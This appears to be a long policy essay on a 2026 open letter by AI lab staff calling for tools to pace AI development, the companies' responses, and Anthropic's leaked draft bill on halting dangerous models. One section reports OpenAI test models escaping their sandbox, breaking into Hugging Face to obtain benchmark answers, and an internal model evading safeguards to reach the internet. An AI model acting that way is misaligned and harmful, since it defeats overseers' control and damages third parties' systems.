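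This request was much smaller than the best-known earlier one, the March 2023 call by Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the new letter, reports that no company paused and that Musk went on to found xAI.

### Why people who disagreed could sign

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi credits its success to careful wording. Employees could support preparing for a slowdown without supporting one. "Pacing" also sounded milder than "pausing", and nobody had to endorse a particular view of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

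Some signatories added comments that show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

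Gao might support a bill in Congress that let an agency halt the training of a model, and Sawyer might oppose it. So while the number of signatures is good evidence that many employees expect AI research to speed up dangerously, it is poor evidence of support for any particular law.

The wording also meant that companies risked little by supporting the letter. In the earlier calculation, the expected cost of endorsing a bill was d × L, where L was the cost of the law to the company. The letter would have imposed no duty on AI companies, so L was close to zero until someone built the tools and used them.

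### Who signed

Some of the most senior people in the industry signed the letter. Dario Amodei signed with four other Anthropic co-founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google's signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment.

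According to a note on the website, signatories commented in a personal capacity and their employers may not share their views. The note mentions only comments, but a signature alone is presumably no more official than a signed comment. The website still gives the job titles of most prominent signatories, which makes their employers hard to ignore.

Signatories had to verify their employment, for example with a company email address. About 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public, according to Huxiu. They did so even though the letter's request was mild.

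The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff that had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July. He searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. The table combines his estimates, which thezvi reproduces, with the companies' first responses.

| Company | Signatures and estimated share of staff | Chief executive | Company | Highest level of commitment |
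|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) | Amodei signed | Supported the petition | Company statement |
| OpenAI | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) | Altman made a similar remark on a podcast | Agreed that the world may need to pace AI | Company statement |
| Google | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) | Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body | Took no position | Executives' signatures |
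| Meta | 63, with no estimate of the share | Zuckerberg argued against the outlook behind such proposals | Declined to comment | Executive's signature |

The denominators are unreliable because people choose which employer to list on LinkedIn, some have no profile, and some still list their old job after they quit. Google's denominator appears to cover only DeepMind, but the website lists signatories as working for "Google", so the 199 may include people from the rest of that much larger company. Searching for a company's name may also count a signatory twice if they left a comment.

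Other estimates differ widely. Huxiu estimated that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed, which would mean the company had only about 2,100 employees. Huxiu gives no source for that headcount, so Trask's figure is more credible. Jasmine Wang later guessed that 8 to 10 percent of all frontier company staff had signed, which also implies a much smaller total workforce than Trask estimated.

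The order of the companies is more reliable than the percentages. OpenAI would match Anthropic's share only if it had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. The dismissed OpenAI researchers counted 394 signatories in October, which raises the company's share only to 3.8 percent. A low share doesn't mean everyone else disagreed. Many employees in sales or finance may never have considered signing, and the most prominent researchers signed at a far higher rate.

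### How the companies responded

Anthropic made the clearest commitment. It posted that "we support this petition" and said its own research had pointed to the same need. It told CNN that the tools should include the ability to slow AI development.

OpenAI was more cautious. Altman said in a podcast interview published the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In its statement, the company placed that need "at some point in the future" and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Stan and thezvi both count this as an endorsement of the letter, but in the text thezvi reproduces, OpenAI supports the idea without mentioning the letter.

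OpenAI also said it wanted to work with "the open-source community". Four days earlier it had joined Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Those models are the hardest to slow down once they are public, so OpenAI had supported two causes that may conflict.

Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The company is not known to have endorsed the letter later. Demis Hassabis had proposed an international standards body two weeks before, so the lack of a company endorsement doesn't mean that Google's AI leadership was opposed.

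Mark Zuckerberg published an article in the Wall Street Journal on the day the letter appeared. According to Huxiu's summary, he argued that the real danger is the belief that only a great concentration of power can make AI safe. He may well have written the article before he saw the letter, so it is evidence of his general view rather than a reply. His worry is serious, because whoever controlled the tools for pacing AI could use them to protect the leading companies from newcomers. But the signatories asked for such tools to be developed and left open who would control them.

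Employees of Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed the letter, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing.

### Did leaders follow their staff?

Anthropic's leaders already agreed with the letter's request. The company had said in June that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work. Hassabis made his proposal on 14 July, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had endorsed it by the time the letter appeared. The letter can't have caused any of these positions.

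Several signatories were part of management, so it is also misleading to treat the letter as a message from staff to management. McKean and King found that companies were more likely to take a political stand when employees and the whole executive team leaned the same way. Anthropic fits that pattern. At Meta, the chief scientist and the chief executive disagreed in public, and the company stayed silent.

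The companies with the largest share of signatories also made the firmest statements. Staff pressure could explain this, but so could leaders who were sympathetic to the letter. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta employees who signed seemed to be disagreeing with theirs. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick found a similar effect with LGBT groups, which employees were more likely to form under a liberal chief executive.

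The letter probably caused OpenAI to issue a company statement that day, because silence would have been awkward after its chief scientist had signed and Anthropic had publicly supported the letter. The change was modest, since Altman had already expressed the same view as an executive.

Amodei describes another way employees can influence a company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this claim, because it justifies Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise standards. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may name a safety practice just to fit in at Anthropic.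 If Amodei is right, rivals respond more to losing recruits than to signatures. But his account concerns safety practices, which a company can change without changing its lobbying.

### What followed by December

The letter called for US government action as part of an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The table compares later events with that request.

| What followed | Who acted | Did it deliver the request? |
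|---|---|---|
| Call for mandatory national safety rules, 9 September | OpenAI | No. OpenAI asked for national rules, and none followed |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September | Amodei | No. He repeated the request and extended it |
| Embedded evaluators, from September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Related measure that could help verify a slowdown |
| Incident hotline with China, September | US government | Related measure, international but without control over pace |
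| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies and President Trump | Related measure on safety checks, with nothing on pace |
| Renewed calls, 30 November | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No, though Anthropic also slowed some of its own work |

In September, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. A week later, Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework" of safety standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Federal rules would bind OpenAI, unlike the letter, so the call for them is a firmer request. But it is only a company statement, and safety standards would not necessarily limit how fast anyone develops AI.

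**Amodei's first essay.** In July Amodei had asked for the means to slow AI development. In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to the letter and borrows its name. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
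3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

The second and third steps are close to what the letter's signatories wanted, but more detailed. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law before they could agree on a pace. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the most feasible, followed by shared testing before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their own successors would be harder still. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

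**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic pledged to take the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI matched the pledge. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. If two companies agreed not to train a model above a certain size, the evaluators inside each could tell the other company whether their host was complying.

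By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators at work. thezvi thinks neither company gives them all the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The commitments are still the most concrete result of the September statements, but the letter's signatories hadn't asked for them, and a company that invites evaluators in by choice can also restrict what they see.

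On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nadella attended but did not sign. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

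Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On legislation, the signers agreed only that in future "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

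Amodei and Zuckerberg, who had taken opposite sides in July, both signed the accord, which shows how little it demanded. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The US government was finally involved, but it had endorsed self-regulation instead of an international effort to control the pace.

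The administration came closer to the international part of the request when it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the agreement in his second essay. The hotline would let the two governments warn each other about a dangerous system and give them a useful channel for later talks, but it wouldn't measure or limit anyone's progress.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. He now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also proposed that a much more capable model should not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he preferred thresholds based on a model's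 capabilities to limits on computing power, but gave no values for those thresholds.

These are designs for the governance tools that the letter's signatories left unspecified, but they are domestic and come from a chief executive, not from an international effort backed by the government. Anthropic's draft federal bill is better evidence of what the company asked legislators to do.

Anthropic also acted on its own by postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait four to six times as long. The gap is understandable, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Amodei describes these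 measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In an essay hours later, Altman and Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and common standards so that careful companies would not lose out. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future a year earlier, so the essay marks a considerable change in what he says, though it does not show a change in what OpenAI lobbies for.

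OpenAI had also taken a small step towards a technical tool for tracking pace. In late November, thezvi reports, it published data on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using perplexity for this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rapid fall suggests rapid progress. If every company published comparable figures, outsiders could see which ones were speeding up. The figures would not capture improvements that companies make after the first stage of training.

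Hassabis, meanwhile, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### The Hugging Face attack as a rival cause

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face about a week before the letter appeared. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents exploit software flaws. The Decoder reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and broke in. Over four days they also targeted another company, Modal Labs.

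The attack could explain both why employees signed and why executives agreed with them. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt viscerally. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He did not list his employees' letter as a reason, but he had signed it himself and had little need to be persuaded by it.

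The attack can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's June statement and Hassabis's proposal both came before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the signatories wrote about automated research, not escaped models. It isn't clear when the organisers began collecting names. All four companies learned of the attack at about the same time, yet Google took no position on the letter and Zuckerberg argued the opposite.

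It better explains how far the executives' statements moved between July and September. thezvi describes the same change in his own thinking. Before the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix its models. OpenAI did pause most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, because an internal model had got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. That pause went further than anything the letter's signatories had requested.

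Employees may have had less influence on safety decisions before the attack than the July letter suggests. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. If the report is accurate, it took a public incident to make executives act after private warnings had failed.

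Executives also had commercial and political reasons to speak out. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought the companies wanted public favour before the midterm elections and their planned share listings, and hoped to set the terms of their own oversight. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democrats had won sweeping midterm victories by 30 November, which made safety legislation more likely.

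Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern because it would apply only to frontier companies, though it would still favour today's leaders over a start-up about to join them. But self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic delayed its next model, which it said was a substantial sacrifice when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

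Staff pressure may have led to that delay. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones, far more than the July signatories had requested. Amodei announced the delay six days later and said that no security incident had prompted it. A company is unlikely to reschedule a major training run in six days, so the news report probably did not cause the decision. The concerns themselves could have, if employees had raised them with their managers earlier.

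## Lobbying texts compared with executives' public statements

In their November essays, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked for limits on the most capable AI systems. Their lobbyists may be asking Congress for the same limits or for much weaker ones. The best way to find out is to compare each executive's words, clause by clause, with what his company gives legislators in writing.

A chief executive may say the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and his company's draft bill may contain such a power. How closely the bill matches the statement depends on who can use the power, what they must prove, how long the stop lasts and which existing powers the bill removes in return.

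A company's lobbying text can differ from an executive's public statements for innocent reasons. The executive may have changed his mind after the lawyers finished the draft. Lobbyists also tend to propose what they think can pass, so they may leave out a clause mainly because they doubt Congress would accept it. But when a company writes its own bill, it can't attribute omissions from the first version to changes made by opponents.

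Lobbying reports can't replace lobbying texts because they don't show which side a company took (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). Nvidia and Anthropic both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, but Nvidia has campaigned against tighter controls on its chips and Anthropic for them.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk, which put the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

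OpenAI had already asked the European Union for lighter rules. The EU AI Act, then a draft, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Some European lawmakers wanted to put general-purpose AI systems in that class by default. OpenAI objected in a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME obtained and published in June 2023. The company wrote that GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.

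The version that the European Parliament approved that June gave developers of general-purpose systems a shorter list of duties instead of treating those systems as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same result, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

Altman's testimony is logically consistent with OpenAI's paper. He wanted licences for powerful models, most of which didn't exist yet, while the company wanted to protect a product it was already selling. Someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a later model might not be. But this combination was also convenient for OpenAI, because it resisted rules that were about to become law while the strict rules it supported were still in the future. The extinction statement burdened OpenAI even less, since it proposed no rules.

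### OpenAI's federal requests in 2025

By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House for relief from state regulation. Its proposals for the AI Action Plan described a voluntary partnership in which companies would give federal officials access to their models and knowledge in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This was a request for pre-emption, because only federal action could free a company from a state's laws.

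The licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 would have been compulsory, and a company that refused to show its model to the licensing agency could have lost the right to operate that model. Under the 2025 proposal, a company that refused would only have lost a benefit.

Altman's statements had changed too. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous". His statements were now closer to OpenAI's lobbying, but only because he had moved towards the company's position. Anyone who checked only whether the two matched would rate OpenAI higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though it was asking for weaker rules.

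OpenAI moved back towards compulsory rules in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national standards. It has not published its own federal bill, so outsiders have no text to compare with that call. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is therefore a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote a bill that was leaked.

### Anthropic's earlier opposition to pre-emption

In 2025 Anthropic's lobbying closely matched the public statements of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Republicans in Congress wanted their budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 30 May 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the proposal, and that this lobbying had angered White House officials. Amodei then criticized the proposal in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from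 the bill.

According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he objected to a ten-year ban with no federal plan to replace the state laws, and he called for a national transparency standard. "Too blunt", the best-known phrase from his own article, is often taken as a rejection of all pre-emption, but a company could agree with both positions and still support pre-emption in return for a strong enough federal law.

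In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" (Anthropic, 2026). The company set itself this demanding test four months before its own bill became public.

### Who could halt a model under Anthropic's draft

Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text. Much of the draft would require frontier AI companies to write safety plans, publish reports on new models, bring in independent evaluators, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce.

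The main dispute is over the power to stop a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not stop one on its own, even in an emergency. Wiblin explains that the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington, DC. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

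The judge could grant the order only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

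An order would last 45 days, and Commerce would have to prove its whole case again to renew it, so keeping a model switched off for a year would take nine successful petitions. If Commerce had an independent 90 percent chance of winning each one, it would have about a 39 percent chance of winning all nine. Its real chance would be higher, because a judge who had granted the first order would probably renew it unless the facts had changed.

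The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the draft's thresholds for halting a model are. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce could therefore have halted OpenAI's models in July only by showing that something much worse was about to happen. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft requires a company to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, so thezvi slightly overstates the problem when he complains that the attack would have triggered nothing under these thresholds.

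A slower danger would be even harder to deal with. The draft defines imminent as "present or impending", and Wiblin asks whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would count. Nobody can be sure until a court decides. The draft's main rival in Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the same problem because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk in the same words.

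### Which state powers would go

The draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risks, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue AI companies under ordinary state liability law.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it warned that without the law's transparency rules, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. A company can consistently support a state law and later ask Congress to replace it if the replacement is stronger, so the strength of the federal rules matters more than whether they pre-empt state law.

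Another clause covers a more important state power, the power to halt "by statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action" a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, the draft would leave this power with the states, because nothing in the leaked text connects the clause to the part that overrides state law. That appears to be a drafting mistake. There is little reason to include the clause unless Anthropic meant to take the power away from states, and critics have assumed that a corrected version would do so.

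### The draft beside Anthropic's public statements

Amodei published an essay with the June framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He has also put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

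| Subject | What Amodei or Anthropic had said | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | Government should be able to block it | Lets one department ask one court for a 45-day order |
| A company that skips its independent evaluation | An agency might bar it from releasing further models | Allows a halt only for an imminent catastrophe |
| Automated AI research | One of four risks that need testing | Includes some safeguards, but it is not one of the three grounds for a halt |
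| Evaluators | Government should explore licensing them, and might assign the best ones at random | Lets them certify themselves, and lets companies pay them |
| State laws | Should survive unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Overrides them without several of those measures |
| Slowing the industry | Companies "must slow the pace" | Nothing |

Some of these gaps come from the way Anthropic wrote the framework. It offered several ways to stop dangerous models and several safeguards against abuse, and invited legislators to mix them. One safeguard was that an agency could act only through the courts, so the draft's reliance on a judge was consistent with the framework. But the draft left out the framework's option of letting an agency stop a model first in an emergency and having a court review the decision afterwards.

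An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals from the framework. This is true of most of the duties the bill places on developers. On enforcement, Anthropic generally chose the cautious options from its own list. It then asked for the pre-emption that it had said only the strongest measures would justify.

The gap in the last row is the easiest to excuse, since Amodei published his first pacing essay only a month before the leak. But Anthropic had supported the Pacing the Frontier letter in its own name in July. In October, Cimino said the company would spend the coming months exploring how government could adjust the whole industry's pace, so Anthropic had not yet turned its public position into a request to legislators.

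### The case for a narrow power

Anthropic had good reason to fear giving officials a broad power to stop AI models. Besides the Pentagon ban, the Trump administration had used export restrictions to make the company suspend two models in June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A hostile official with that power could threaten Anthropic over its politics while ignoring a more reckless company.

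Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, takes this argument seriously. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in its emergency shutdown power and its power to write new rules. Those are also the provisions a president could most easily turn against a company he disliked. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave evaluators better access to information than FRONTIER did. Hashim dislikes the draft but prefers its security rules to FRONTIER's.

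In the same defence, Cimino says that the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds come from California law. He also says a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which matters because companies may use their most capable systems internally for months before release. thezvi agreed that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals.

But the draft would protect Anthropic from only some kinds of abuse. Cimino says the draft leaves export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. An official who wanted to punish the company could still try the tool the government used in June. The limits on the new power would mainly restrain officials who were worried about a catastrophe and had no better law to use.

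### The case against the draft

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had praised OpenAI's conduct in Illinois, said Anthropic's bill made him "viscerally angry". He argues that it would protect the public less than existing law does, because state courts can already order companies to stop dangerous activities. He also objects that the bill requires a judge to consider the harm an order would cause but doesn't mention the harm of letting the model run. A sensible judge would probably consider both, but a company's lawyers could point out that the law mentions only the first.

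Wiblin shares the worry about a hostile president, but he thinks it supports a different solution. If Anthropic doesn't trust the executive branch, it could leave the power to halt models with states such as California. Or it could keep federal control and let state attorneys general petition the same court in Washington. Under either change, a single Commerce Secretary couldn't leave everyone unprotected by refusing to act. This seems to be the strongest objection to the draft, because Wiblin accepts Anthropic's main reason for writing it.

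Cimino compared the proposed court process to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. thezvi replied that under US workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. If Anthropic copied that process, its bill would be considerably stronger.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be strict. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the government license them. Bullock therefore expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned in its own framework about companies that shop for an easy evaluator. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could fix the problem if the evaluators turned out to be lax.

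Some critics wanted stricter rules, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the draft's lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian news report.

Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. In the earlier calculation, the cost of endorsing a bill depended on L, the cost of the resulting law. Pre-emption can make L negative. Suppose the federal duties would cost a company $60 million a year, but the law would also remove state duties costing $40 million and prevent future ones costing $50 million. L would then be minus $30 million, so the law would save the company money. These figures are invented, but they show why support for a federal bill that includes pre-emption is weaker evidence of sacrifice than support for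 a state bill that adds duties.

Anthropic has kept supporting some state bills. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic backed a bill in Massachusetts while OpenAI's policy executives wrote to lawmakers to object to the AI provisions. A company that only wanted to escape state rules would have little reason to back the bill.

### Staff silence and promised revisions

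thezvi published his first commentary quickly, partly so that Anthropic employees could look into the draft and ask questions. Wiblin appealed to them directly to say that it was a bad proposal. No public criticism of the draft by an Anthropic employee has come to light, even though hundreds of them had signed the pacing letter less than three months earlier.

They may have complained internally, or they may have shared the company's fear of the administration. They also had very little time. Cimino published his defence on 18 October, two days after the leak, and it already contained most of the concessions:

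- Anthropic would rewrite the pre-emption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough", so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.
- It would reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage.
- It would propose requirements for evaluators and ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.
- It would look into stricter rules on reporting incidents.

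These promises address almost every point the outside critics raised, but by Wiblin's reading, Anthropic has not offered their biggest demand, which is to let states halt training or deployment themselves. Wiblin adds that Amodei listed the bill among the things Anthropic could have handled better, but blamed communication.

On 5 November Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft, and Anthropic had not published a revised version by the start of December. In his second essay, Amodei asks for a stronger federal power to block models than the October draft contains. A revised bill would show whether Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for that stronger power too.

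The company has reportedly defended a similar position in the Senate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a bipartisan agreement. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, but pushed for companies to publicly disclose their risks. If the sources are right, its lobbyists wanted stricter transparency rules and looser enforcement rules, as in the draft.

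Congress has moved away from the trade that Anthropic proposed. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of FRONTIER's two sponsors, published an outline that would change the bill's pre-emption clause so that federal rules set a minimum that states could exceed. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the state's deadline.

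### The latest lobbying reports

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record for federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines the quarterly figures with first-half totals from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

| Company | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
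| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | No exact figure reported; it regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter |
| Meta | — | $5.9 million |

Meta spent more in that one quarter than Anthropic did in nine months. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that no other Big Tech company spent as much. OpenAI's total was about 70 percent higher than in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose in the same months that both companies' leaders became more vocal about slowing down, but the totals don't show how much of the money was spent on that subject.

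UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed lobbying on the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, export controls, data centres' electricity costs and President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for sharing information. It contacted Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Commerce and State.

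Published summaries of the two companies' reports don't list pacing or automated AI research, and no such entry is known in Google's or Meta's reports. The summaries are short, so the full reports may list one of these topics, and a broad entry such as "AI safety oversight" could cover conversations about pace.

OpenAI's antitrust entry comes closest, because rivals that agreed to slow down might break competition law. But protection for sharing information, such as details of a cyberattack, would not by itself let companies agree to limit their progress.

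According to thezvi, Anthropic was still offering its draft bill to Congress in September, so some of that work probably falls within the third quarter. The published summaries of Anthropic's report don't mention the draft.

### Trade associations

A company can also lobby through a trade association whose position differs from its own. In California, OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing bills that the Business Software Alliance opposed. The alliance has listed OpenAI among its members, so legislators may have heard support from the company and opposition from a group it helps to fund. The difference may arise because the alliance also represents many ordinary software firms. Even so, a member can try to influence a bill under its own name and also through the alliance, without being named.

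The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members have long included Google and Meta, wants a single national rulebook for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, and in May 2026 asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed the bill. The association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

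Hundreds of Google and Meta employees and several of their senior scientists signed the pacing letter two months after that veto request. The association's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, signed the association's letter, and neither company has said publicly whether it agreed with the request.
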